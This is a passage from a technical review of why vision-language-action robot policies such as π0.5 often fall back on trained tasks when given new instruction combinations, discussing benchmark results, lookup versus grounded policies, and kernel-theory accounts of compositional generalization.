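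The two touching rates can overlap, because a trial counts towards both if the gripper touches the trained object and then touches the named one. On the tasks with several steps, π0.5's rates were 51.6 and 58.4 percent, which add up to 110, so the gripper must have touched both objects in at least a tenth of the trials. The completion rates are better evidence of which goal the arm was pursuing, since it can't complete a pick-and-place task by brushing against an object in passing.

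The averages also combine very different results. On the tasks with background objects, π0 touched the named object in 70.9 percent of trials and the trained one in 37.1 percent. X-VLA completed 47.6 percent of the multi-step requests and carried out the trained task instead in 9.1 percent. Neither policy completed any request that named a different object to pick up.

Every LIBERO-CF task gives the policy an instruction it hadn't practised in that scene, but the tasks don't strictly isolate new combinations. The 15 tasks with objects absent from fine-tuning mainly test whether pretraining supplies the missing knowledge, and the other groups aren't sorted by whether the words of an instruction had appeared in fine-tuning.

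To see how much the trained object mattered, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scene and repeated the tasks with background objects. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, contact with the named object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent and completion from 20 to 40 percent. The policies were evidently more capable of carrying out these requests than their earlier results showed. Part of the gain could have come from luck, since an arm that ignored the instruction would also hit the right object more often with one fewer object in the scene. But π0.5's completion rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, which is probably too large an increase to explain by luck alone.

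The researchers found a similar pattern on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the main task was to pick up the middle one. The arm took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one.

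In another scene, the phrase giving the can's location steered the arm away from its most practised target, but not always to the right one. There were three cans of corn, one on the table, one on a plate and one in a bowl, and the main task was to pick up the can on the table. When the instruction was to take the can in the bowl, the arm went to the plate in 5 of 10 trials and never to the can on the table. When the instruction named the plate, the arm went to the bowl twice.

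A policy can also fall back on a trained sequence by continuing it after the instructed task is done. π0.5 had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it frequently added the banana.

### What the arm did when one part of the phrase changed

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) altered LIBERO tasks in various ways and recorded π0.5 in 381 trials. A person then compared each video with the original task, the new request and the other training tasks.

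The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69 percent of the trials. It did the original task in 52 percent, a different trained task in 15 percent, and a mixture of trained tasks in about 1 percent. It followed or nearly followed the new request in 27 percent, and its behaviour was incoherent in 4 percent. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials, and the two labellers agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91 percent of them (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

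GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different design, followed familiar behaviour in 73 percent of the same 381 tests and followed the request in 14 percent. Its behaviour was incoherent in the remaining 13 percent, mostly on Goal.

These totals combine trials with new phrases and trials with moved objects. In the 69 trials based on the Object suite, the instruction stayed the same and only the objects moved. In another 60, the researchers reworded the bowl's starting location and moved the bowl to match, so the familiar behaviour could still be correct. In the remaining 252 trials, the instruction required something other than the familiar behaviour. π0.5 still followed familiar behaviour in 216 of them (86 percent), followed the request in 26 (10 percent), and was incoherent in 10. The table shows the main kinds of change.

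| What changed in the instruction | Trials | Original task | Another trained task | Request followed | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: the object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: the destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial: the object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: the destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
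| Long: one of two objects | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: the destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is one short because in one trial the arm mixed parts of different trained tasks.

In one example, the instruction named a plate instead of a bowl as the object to put on the cabinet, but the arm grasped the bowl cleanly and put it there. Taken alone, this could be partial compliance, since the arm obeyed everything except "plate". The Spatial trials with changed destinations are easier to interpret, because the arm followed the original placement movement in all 30. Merely ignoring the new destination would not explain why the arm consistently moved to the old one, so the behavior is familiar-goal fallback.

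Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary success rates on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered tasks. They found that its published code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new one, so even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have appeared to ignore the change. With this corrected, π0.5 succeeded in 11 to 53 percent of trials with a new request, depending on the suite, compared with 92 to 99 percent on the original tasks. The lowest score was on the Object suite, where a hand-written controller that knew the objects' positions succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, so the requests were feasible.

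### Following a moving object that is the wrong one

The trials with moved objects show that a policy can use vision well and still go to the wrong object. When Chen and colleagues shifted the named object by 10 cm, the arm adjusted and followed the instruction in 25 of 30 trials. When they instead swapped the named object with another, the arm went to the object now in the named one's usual place in 25 of 30 trials.

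They then combined the two changes by swapping the objects and moving the one now in the usual place by 10 cm. In all nine trials, the arm followed this wrong object to its new position. An arm replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it, and one that had connected the instruction to the right object would have gone to that object instead.

None of these instructions was new, so the trials don't directly test new combinations of words. But they do show that smooth corrections on the way to an object are poor evidence that the policy has understood which object the phrase names.

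### Does the scene or the phrase select the familiar behaviour?

The two groups explain the failures differently. Fang and colleagues think vision overrides language because the scene makes some actions so likely that the words cannot shift the policy away from them. Chen and colleagues think language selects which familiar behaviour to run and vision then guides the arm through it, which would make the model a lookup policy.

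The Goal suite is the best place to compare these explanations because its scene doesn't favour any one of the ten tasks. The policies succeed in 96 to 98 percent of trials with the instruction and in 3 to 10 percent without it, so vision alone doesn't determine their behaviour. A policy that picked one of the tasks without reading the instruction would succeed about 10 percent of the time.

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested a modified π0.5 on reworded instructions for the Goal tasks. It succeeded in 75.6 percent of trials, but in only 2.9 percent when its main language input named a different task.

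These tests use familiar tasks, so they don't show what determines a policy's behaviour when it is asked to do a task it wasn't trained on. The 120 Goal trials that Chen and colleagues labelled are more useful for that question. The arm carried out the original task in 55 trials and a different trained task in 44.

The 55 trials in which the policy performed the original task are better evidence that the phrase had an effect than the 44 trials Chen and colleagues stress. They argue that a policy that ignored language would have stayed with the original task. But on Goal the scene is the same for all ten tasks, so such a policy would perform the original only about a tenth of the time. Only the unchanged words could have pointed the policy to the original task.

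A policy that ignored the phrase could have produced many of the 44 switches by chance. But when Chen and colleagues ranked the ten trained instructions by how closely their wording matched the new phrase, the instruction for the task the arm performed ranked first in 22 of 45 switches, compared with the four or five expected from random matching. Readouts of the policy's internal state also support their account.

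On Spatial and Long, both explanations predict the observed behaviour, because changing one word leaves the scene and most of the phrase pointing to the original task. A better test pairs the scene with a familiar instruction from a different task. Chen and colleagues tried this on Long, in only 12 trials, and found that neither the scene nor the instruction fully determined what the arm did. The arm performed the scene's original task in 3 trials, another trained task in 2 and a mixture in 4. It followed the instruction in 2 and was incoherent in 1.

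The results without instructions suggest that the scene influences a policy more when it predicts the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2 percent of Object trials without instructions, and it completed the trained task against instructions more often than the other three policies. The two explanations may therefore each be right about different scenes. Where training paired a scene with only one task, the scene is enough to trigger that task. Where several tasks shared a scene, the policy had to use the words, but it could learn to tell ten phrases apart without learning what each word contributes.

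This would also help explain why policies fail more often when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In tests by Yin and Zhang, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.0 percent on the original Goal instructions to 73.6 percent on paraphrases, and that of SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, fell from 72.0 to 4.5 percent. But a failure on a paraphrase doesn't always mean that the policy mistook the task. Yin and Zhang compared the movements π0.5 predicted from a paraphrase with those it predicted from each of the ten original instructions, and the closest match was the right task in 94 percent of cases. Some failures on new combinations may likewise come from unfamiliar wording that disrupts the movements, so tests of new combinations need paraphrases as a control.

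### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Several groups have tried to make VLAs follow the words more closely. Fang and colleagues do it without retraining the policy. At each decision, they compute one movement with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and then use

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

With ω = 1, the policy moves as it ordinarily would. A larger ω amplifies the instruction's effect on the movement. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more heavily on the scene.

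The simplest version gets a₀ by leaving out the instruction. On LIBERO-CF, this raised how often π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8 to 40.5 percent, and how often it completed the requested task from 13.2 to 16.8 percent. A second version, which gets a₀ from a separate model trained without language, raised these rates to 46.3 and 21.7 percent. It also reduced completion of the trained task from 60.9 to 36.2 percent, but the arm was still more likely to complete that task than the requested one.

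OpenVLA-OFT completed only 2.1 percent of requests even with the second version. If the instruction barely changes the movement, there is little to amplify.

On the real robot, the second version raised the rate of contact with the correct target by 9.4 percentage points on average and the success rate by 17.2 points. In a further test, the researchers removed the single demonstration of each of four alternative tasks, so the policy had no training on those phrases in those scenes. Guidance raised success at putting a cup on a plate from 3 to 8 out of 10, but the arm failed all ten trials for each of the left cup, the right cup and the basket, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations of each alternative, success with the left cup rose to 4 out of 10 without guidance and 8 out of 10 with it.

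Lian and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, LangForce, rewards the network when its internal summary of the coming action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. This raised average success from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training data. On a real robot, the policy put a red block in a box in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the same model without LangForce. The training data had no red blocks, but the task was to put away all the blocks, so it's unclear how much success depended on the colour word.

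### Adding instructions that the scene can't predict

Another approach removes the shortcut from the data. In *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model takes an image from an existing recording and generates instructions for other things the robot could have done. If the recording shows a robot putting corn in a pot and a plate is visible, the model might generate "put the corn on the plate". It also breaks the new instruction into simple commands, and a separate policy turns each command into movements. The same image then appears in training with several instructions that require different actions, so a policy trained on this data cannot infer the instruction from the image alone.

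Eleven people judged 440 of the labels generated for a wheeled robot and found about 70 percent of the alternative instructions accurate. Training on the labels still helped. Glossop and colleagues tested the robot on 27 instructions, such as moving along a wall, and report a 27 percent improvement, presumably in percentage points, since they also describe it as roughly doubling the success rate.

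A robot arm policy was trained with about 500,000 alternative instructions generated from 60,000 recordings. It succeeded about twice as often as a standard policy when the scene contained distracting objects, but did about equally well without them. This is consistent with the gain coming from better instruction following, since the words matter less when the scene allows only one plausible task.

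Chen and colleagues reversed the procedure, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the scene so that a different movement was required. Using a real UR5e robot arm, they compared policies that were each trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy was trained on a single layout, with four objects and a box in fixed positions. The others were trained on that layout and three mirrored versions of it, with 100 demonstrations in each. The table gives successes out of 40 trials.

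| Training | Original layout | Positions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 | 3 |
| Four layouts | 37 | 30 |
| Four layouts, with matching demonstrations trained together | 37 | 35 |

The improvement from 3 to 35 is for objects in new positions. The instruction was always to pick up a named object and put it in the box, and every phrase had appeared in training. A policy can pass this test by learning to find each named object in any position, and still fail on a new combination of words.

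The same method had mixed effects on changed requests in LIBERO. Between versions of π0.5 with the same training budget, success on these requests rose from 20.6 to 35.7 percent on Goal and from 23.0 to 31.3 percent on Object, but barely changed on Long and did not change on Spatial. When the researchers repeated the 381 trials, π0.5 followed the request in 48 percent of them, up from 27 percent. They had also changed which parts of the network they trained for that comparison, so the new data may not account for all of the difference.

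On Spatial, retraining made the policy respond to a new destination but not to a new object. When the instruction named a new destination, the standard policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials by an automatic count, and the retrained one in only 3. When the instruction named a different object, both still picked up the bowl. The added data showed destinations in different places, but every Spatial instruction still named the bowl, so the policy could learn those tasks without using that word. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help much either. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the original LIBERO data, success on new requests remained at least 34 points below success on the trained tasks in every suite.

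### Policies without narrow fine-tuning

Most of these figures describe policies fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks, with many demonstrations of each. Chen and colleagues say they did not test general-purpose policies without such fine-tuning. The 69 percent rate therefore shouldn't be applied to VLAs in general, especially since Chen and colleagues chose changes likely to expose this kind of failure.

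Pretraining can still help a policy after fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup, then instructed it to pick up a Rubik's cube and a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. It picked up the Rubik's cube in 5 of 10 trials and the basketball in 6 of 10. In most of the failed trials, it reached for the cup.

Broader training data may weaken the link between scene and task, but it doesn't necessarily remove it. Lian and colleagues trained a model on two large, varied collections of real robot recordings without giving it the instructions. Its error in predicting the recorded actions was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model that received the instructions. The instructions helped, but much of the behaviour was predictable from the images alone. The model without instructions failed almost completely on SimplerEnv, so a low error on recordings doesn't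 guarantee useful behaviour elsewhere.

Glossop and colleagues used for comparison a standard robot-arm policy trained on the same 60,000 recordings, which cover a much wider range than LIBERO. When the scene allowed several plausible actions, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth, the policy often wavered between them rather than smoothly completing the wrong task. Someone watching the arm might not have been able to tell what goal it was pursuing.

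## Why training can leave the meaning of a new phrase undetermined

In the toy world, two agents can behave identically on all eight trained phrases and still do different things when told "red square". Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well, so a perfect training score doesn't show which one the network learned.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

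Chen and colleagues describe two idealised policies of this kind. In both, s is the scene, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action. A grounded policy works out what the phrase refers to in the present scene and acts on that:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))).

Here r(ℓ) is what the words describe, such as something red and square, and g(s, r(ℓ)) is the object in the scene that fits that description. The right side is the probability of each action once the policy has found that object.

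A lookup policy matches the phrase to the nearest trained phrase and runs the behaviour learned for it:

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), with k(ℓ) = argminⱼ d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ)).

The function f turns a phrase into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and ℓⱼ is the j-th trained phrase. The argmin returns the j with the smallest distance, so k(ℓ) is the index of the trained phrase nearest to ℓ. A trained phrase is at distance 0 from itself, so the policy always runs the right behaviour for it.

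The second equation leaves out the scene. Chen and colleagues treat it as an idealisation, because real policies keep adjusting their movements to what the camera shows. Objects in the toy world change places, so the behaviour learned for "blue square" has to include finding the blue square. A lookup policy can do this with eight separate routines, but nothing connects the "red" in "red circle" to the "red" in "red triangle".

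A simple grounded policy gives each object one point for every word that describes it and goes to the object with the most points. For "blue circle", a blue circle gets 2 points and every other object gets 0 or 1. The lookup policy goes to the blue circle too. Neither policy makes a mistake on any trained phrase, so minimising training error doesn't determine which one is learned.

For "red square", the grounded policy gives the red square 2 points. Blue squares, green squares, red circles and red triangles get 1 point each. The lookup policy has no routine for "red square", and the phrases for those four objects each differ from it by one word. If every word counts equally, the four phrases tie. In a real network, f is unlikely to put all four at exactly the same distance. If differences in shape count for more than differences in colour, "blue square" and "green square" will be nearer than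 "red circle". Training frequency could also break the tie in favour of the phrase with the most demonstrations, although it doesn't appear in the equation.

The other objects in the scene determine whether a test can distinguish the two policies. The table shows where each policy goes when told "red square", assuming that a lookup policy goes to the object most like its usual target when that target is missing.

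| Objects in the scene | Grounded policy | Lookup policy nearest to "blue square" | Lookup policy nearest to "red circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, green triangle | Red square | Red square | Red square |
| Red square, blue square | Red square | Blue square | Red square |
| Red square, red circle | Red square | Red square | Red circle |
| Red square and all four neighbours | Red square | Blue square | Red circle |

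The last scene is the only one where a lookup policy fails no matter which neighbour it uses. In more than a third of gSCAN's test scenes for "yellow square", the target could be identified without using both words, so some lookup policies would have passed those trials.

### A policy that avoids the right object

The demonstrations also fit policies that are neither grounded nor lookup policies. Red squares appear in the toy world's training scenes but are never the target, so a network could learn to give one point per matching word and subtract 1.5 points from any red square. The subtraction never causes an error in training. But when the goal is "red square", it leaves the red square with 0.5 points, fewer than any of its four neighbours.

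This would look like familiar-goal fallback, but the cause is a habit of avoiding one kind of object, regardless of the phrase. Such a habit could explain why the gSCAN baseline went to red squares less often than chance, and why training it to walk to red squares described in other ways removed most of the problem. Ruis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

If training underspecifies the meaning of new phrases, we should also expect runs that differ only in their random starting point to agree on trained phrases and disagree on new ones. This happened with yellow squares in gSCAN.

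### Narrow demonstrations

Robot demonstrations can leave even more of a phrase's meaning undetermined. Chen and colleagues use the term conditional action support for the range of expert movements that the training data contain for one instruction. If the can is in the same corner in every demonstration of "pick up the can", the support is narrow, and a policy can succeed in training without learning to find the can.

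The training objective doesn't rule this out. Both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a movement. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network then predicts a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average

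E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ].

If the instruction almost determines the movement, replacing both s and ℓ with k(ℓ) hardly changes this average. A network whose output does not depend on the can's position will then have close to the lowest possible error.

Demonstrating each instruction in rearranged scenes, as Chen and colleagues did, helps only if the policy can tell the scenes apart. They first mirrored the scenes of the Object suite from front to back. This changed the required movement but kept the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. When they mirrored the scenes from left to right instead, success was 93 percent.

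Further practice on the trained tasks doesn't determine what a new phrase means, because a lookup policy already earns full reward on them. Chen and colleagues ran 40 rounds of reinforcement learning on a π0.5 model that had first learned from demonstrations. Its success rate during this training rose from about 80 to 88 percent. On swapped objects and changed requests, its success rate stayed within 4 percentage points of its starting value in every suite.

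Varied scenes can't rule out every kind of lookup. A policy also needs to encounter the word "can" in different phrases to learn what it contributes to "pick up the can".

### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can also pursue a familiar goal because the scene predicts the task. Chen and colleagues describe this with the conditional entropy H(T | x), the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the cue x is known. For a single value of x, this uncertainty is −Σ p(T | x) log₂ p(T | x) bits, and H(T | x) is the average over all values of x.

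In LIBERO, H(T | ℓ) is about 0, and so is H(T | s) in every suite except Goal. Goal's ten tasks share one scene, so if they are equally common, H(T | s) = log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The remaining uncertainty can also fall between these values. For example, it is 0.47 bits if 90 percent of the demonstrations in a toy layout come with "red circle" and the rest with one other phrase.

Lian and colleagues found that instructions added little on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model with instructions.

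They explain this with Bayes' theorem, which splits a policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

Bayes' rule lets us write the policy as p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v), where a is the action, v is the image and ℓ is the instruction. The vision-only prior p(a | v) is the probability of the action given only the image. The fraction is the language term, which measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once the action is known. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the numerator and denominator are both 1, and the policy reduces to the prior.

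Suppose the prior puts a probability of 0.9 on going to the red circle and 0.1 on going to the red square, and the language term weights the red square twice as heavily as the red circle. The combined weights are then 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 2, so the agent still goes to the red circle 82 percent of the time. The language term would have to weight the red square nine times as heavily to make the two equally likely. A policy can therefore respond correctly to the phrase and still usually carry out the familiar task.

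Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped over 50 trials. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object, and most stayed there with no instruction. With a different instruction, they were spread around both the usual object and the named one. The new words shifted the policy's behavior but did not override its learned bias toward the usual object. A strict lookup policy should instead choose the same object each time it receives the same phrase.

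The factorization alone doesn't explain why the language term is weak, because it is an identity that holds for any policy, including one that follows every instruction perfectly. If an instruction never occurs with the scene in training, p(ℓ | v) is 0 in the training data, so the language term is 0/0 and could take any value. This is underspecification again, because no demonstration shows what to do when the scene suggests one task and the instruction names another.

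Xu, Zhu and colleagues used the same factorization earlier in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and attributed the weak language term to an imbalance in the data. A demonstration with T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction, which they argue encourages the network to rely on vision. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because demonstrations in the Goal suite also have one instruction each, and policies trained on them nearly always fail without the instruction. Whether the images predict the instruction seems to matter more.

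Xu and colleagues respond by training the two factors separately. For grasping, an existing model, AnyGrasp, proposes grasps from the image alone, and a second model scores them against the instruction. The second model doesn't have to learn to grasp, so it can be small and retain more of the language knowledge in its pretrained parts.

### What kernel theory predicts

None of this explains when a network will learn the grounded rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, answer this question for a simpler class of learners called kernel models. A kernel model's output for a new input x is

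f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, K measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers aᵢ are learned.

This resembles a lookup policy, but combining many neighbours can give a very different result from copying the nearest one. Suppose "red square" has four neighbours, "blue square", "green square", "red circle" and "red triangle", and each gets one vote. If they vote for whole objects, each of those four objects gets one vote and the red square gets none. If they vote on colour and shape separately, red and square get two votes each and the other colours and shapes get one each, so the red square wins.

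The same similarities can therefore produce either fallback or the correct answer, depending on whether the network treats objects as wholes or as sets of properties. Spilsbury and Ilin's BabyAI module that matched words to properties did far better on held-out pairs than their module that matched words to whole objects.

Lippl and Stachenfeld make several assumptions:

- Each input consists of a fixed number of components, such as a colour and a shape.
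- The similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share.
- The features come from a network with fixed random weights and infinitely many units per layer.
- Training adjusts only the final layer, starting from zero, and so finds the smallest weights that fit the data.
- The output is a single number.

They prove that such a model can only add up values for the components and combinations of components it encountered in training. For a trained pair (z₁, z₂), its output is

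f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model memorise any training set. It is absent for a new pair, so only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) remains. The grounded policy that gives one point per matching word is also a sum of this kind, and so is the small transformer that Sikarwar and colleagues reverse-engineered.

The model therefore cannot solve some tasks. Suppose items A and C belong to one class, D and F belong to another, and the task is to decide whether two items are in the same class. If the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new, the first two should get high scores and the last two low ones. But the scores for A–C and D–F add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and so do the scores for A–F and D–C. The model therefore cannot score both same-class pairs above both mixed pairs, however many other pairs it trains on.

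### Two ways to fail at a learnable task

Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways a kernel model can fail even when a sum would give the right answer.

They call the first a memorization leak. Training spreads the weight over all the available terms, so some of what f₁ and f₂ should represent ends up in f₁₂, which is no help with a new pair. To study this, they use a task in which every item has a hidden value and the model has to output the sum of two values. Training covers every pair that includes at least one of p chosen items. Under some symmetry conditions, the output for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

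m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features represent single components as opposed to pairs. Its largest possible value is 0.5, at which m = 1 and there is no distortion.

| Chosen items (p) | m when S = 0.4 | m when S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Training on more varied pairings reduces the error, and so does using features that keep the components separate. In a very deep random network, S approaches 0 and the model becomes a lookup table. This table has no useful entry for a new pair because, unlike the lookup policy of Chen and colleagues, it doesn't search for the nearest trained pair.

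If an agent's scores for all the objects in a scene shrank by the same factor, the correct object would still score highest. But its lead would be smaller, so a strong vision-only prior could more easily make the agent choose a different object. This is an extrapolation, since Lippl and Stachenfeld do not study policies.

The second kind of failure is shortcut bias. In another task, a context cue determines which of two features gives the correct category. Lippl and Stachenfeld held out combinations of the two features. In the hardest version, the remaining examples were so unbalanced that the context alone predicted the category two thirds of the time. Depending on the network's depth and type of unit, some models used this shortcut, memorized the exceptions and got every held-out case wrong, while others got them all right. In an easier version, the context alone was right only 9/16 of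 the time, and far more models generalized.

If robot policies behave similarly, they could fall back on the scene even when it doesn't completely determine the task. A policy could follow the scene most of the time and memorise the exceptions.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary trained networks, using pictures of digits and everyday objects. Sums of this kind predicted the networks' responses well. The outputs for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the hardest context task, the networks scored below chance.

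The theory doesn't cover inputs of varying length, and Lippl and Stachenfeld have not tested it on very large models. Its restrictions may not apply to networks that change their internal features during training.

### Conditions that guarantee the right answer

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, looks for conditions under which success in training guarantees success on new combinations. The network's steps must match the task's steps, and each intermediate result must have exactly one internal code.

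Li's example is the function (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where each x is 0 or 1 and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. Suppose the network first computes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and has only two codes for the result. The inputs 10 and 01 then share a code, so the network treats 100 like 010, which was in training. If 10 had its own code, the second step would receive that code with x₃ = 0 for the first time, and training would not have determined its output.

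A network that gives each of the eight trained phrases its own code has the same problem with "red square". To meet Li's condition, it would have to use the same code for "red" in "red circle", "red triangle" and "red square".

Li calls the condition both necessary and sufficient, but the proof of necessity assumes that a guarantee is possible only if the inputs to every step appeared in training. A network that doesn't meet the condition may still handle a new phrase correctly. Li also suggests informally that a network tends to repeat outputs from training when the correct output is new. This tendency would favour fallback, but Li offers no experimental evidence for it.

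The training data must also allow a network to tell the words' meanings apart. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) draws on a theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues, which requires that examples sharing one property vary enough in their others. If "red" only ever appeared in "red circle", a network could not tell whether "red" referred to the colour or the shape. The theorem concerns smooth functions, and the paper calls the connection to its own experiments on image generators only suggestive.

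### Comparing the predictions with experiments

The accounts differ in what should help a policy and in which wrong goal it should choose.

| Account | Data that should help | Design that should help | Likely wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by phrase | Each word in more phrases | A separate role for each word | The goal of the nearest trained phrase |
| Scene predicts task | Several tasks in each scene | A stronger language term | The scene's usual task |
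| Kernel theory | More pairings and fewer shortcuts | Features that keep components apart | Whatever a shortcut favours |

Under all three accounts, repeating the same demonstrations should help little with new requests. Chen and colleagues found this when they quadrupled the original data. On the Object suite with swapped objects, success even fell from 40 to 24 percent, although they did only one training run for each amount of data.

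Another of their results is harder to explain by lookup. Training on demonstrations of trained phrases in rearranged scenes also improved performance on changed requests in the Goal and Object suites, even though these demonstrations added no new phrases. Having to find objects in different places may have led the network to connect words with objects, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The evidence on architecture and training order is fairly good. In *APT*, the part of the network that produces actions learns from images and movements before it receives any instructions. Compared with training the same design in one stage, this raised success on a pick-and-place test from 66 to 92 percent with unseen containers and from 56 to 84 percent with unseen objects. These tests involve new objects, so they don't isolate new combinations of familiar words.

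Strengthening the language term can make a policy less successful when objects swap places. On LIBERO-PRO, *APT* reports that LangForce succeeded in 10 to 48 percent of trials with changed requests, depending on the suite, but only 2 to 11 percent when the instruction stayed the same and the objects swapped places. π0.5 succeeded in at most 1 percent of trials with changed requests and 8 to 38 percent with swapped objects. Its low success with changed requests may be due to faulty benchmark code, since Chen and colleagues measured much higher success after correcting it.

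The best evidence on which wrong goal a policy pursues comes from the 45 Goal trials in which π0.5 switched to a different trained task. Similarity of wording was enough to single out the performed task in only about half of these trials. Chen and colleagues also compared the internal state that the policy's action-producing part reads for the new phrase with the state it reads for each trained instruction in the same scene. The performed task's state was the closest to the new phrase's state in 34 of the 45 trials and among the three closest in 43.

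This supports a form of lookup in which similarity between the network's internal states matters more than shared words. But these states feed directly into the policy's movements, so we would expect some match even if the policy doesn't work by lookup. The 45 trials also exclude those in which the policy kept to the original task.

GR00T-N1.7 behaved incoherently in 27.5 percent of the Goal trials, compared with 5 percent for π0.5. Neither lookup nor a strong vision-only prior explains incoherent behaviour, since either should lead the policy to perform some trained task competently. A network might behave incoherently if it blends the movements for several similar phrases, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

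Neither account covers execution failures, either. When Fang and colleagues removed the trained task's object from the scene, π0 touched the named object in 92.7 percent of trials but completed the request in only 51.1 percent. The gSCAN agents that never reached targets to the south-west had also identified the right cell. In LIBERO-PRO's Goal scenes with swapped objects, the *APT* policy mostly followed the instruction but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles.

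## Whether the words of an untrained goal reveal what the agent intends

Someone who finds "red square" in an agent's list of goals will probably assume that the agent is trying to reach a red square. "Intends" can be taken in a modest sense here, as having a goal that explains what the agent does, without implying that the agent has wishes or plans as a person does. Even in this sense, going from the words to the intent takes an argument with three premises:

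1. The agent received this phrase as its goal, or chose it.
2. On trained phrases, the agent's behaviour matched the words.
3. Each word contributes the same meaning in a new combination as it did in training.

The conclusion is that the agent now pursues what the phrase describes.

### How each premise can fail

An IMAGINE agent announces its goal phrase to its partner and feeds the same phrase to its own policy, which leaves little doubt about which phrase it is using. Other systems put a step between the phrase and the component that acts. In LMA3 a language model interprets the phrase for the controller, and in OMNI-EPIC the robots never receive it. In these systems, an accurate record of the phrase describes the input to a component other than the one that acts.

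When an agent's behaviour matches a trained phrase, the match is good evidence that the phrase describes what the agent intends only if the scene could have exposed a mismatch. On LIBERO's Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without the instruction as with it, so its behaviour matched the words without depending on them.

The argument from old phrases to new ones depends on the premise about word meanings. Philosophers have offered a general reason to accept that premise for human thought. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Their explanation, which *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes, is that the content of a complex representation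 depends on the contents of its parts and on how they fit together.

If every agent worked like this, the premise would need no further argument. But Fodor and Pylyshyn use systematicity to argue against explaining the mind by connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, except perhaps as the machinery that runs a system of structured symbols. On their view, one can't assume that a network is systematic just because people are.

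The experiments support the premise that the words of an untrained goal reveal what the agent intends, but only for some kinds of combination. On gSCAN, results from the cross-modal transformer of Qiu and colleagues supported it for pairs of colour and shape but not for "pull" with "while spinning". On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, retraining π0.5 on rearranged scenes made it respond to new destinations but not to new objects. The premise therefore needs to be tested separately for each kind of combination, because good results on colours are little evidence about destinations or manners of moving.

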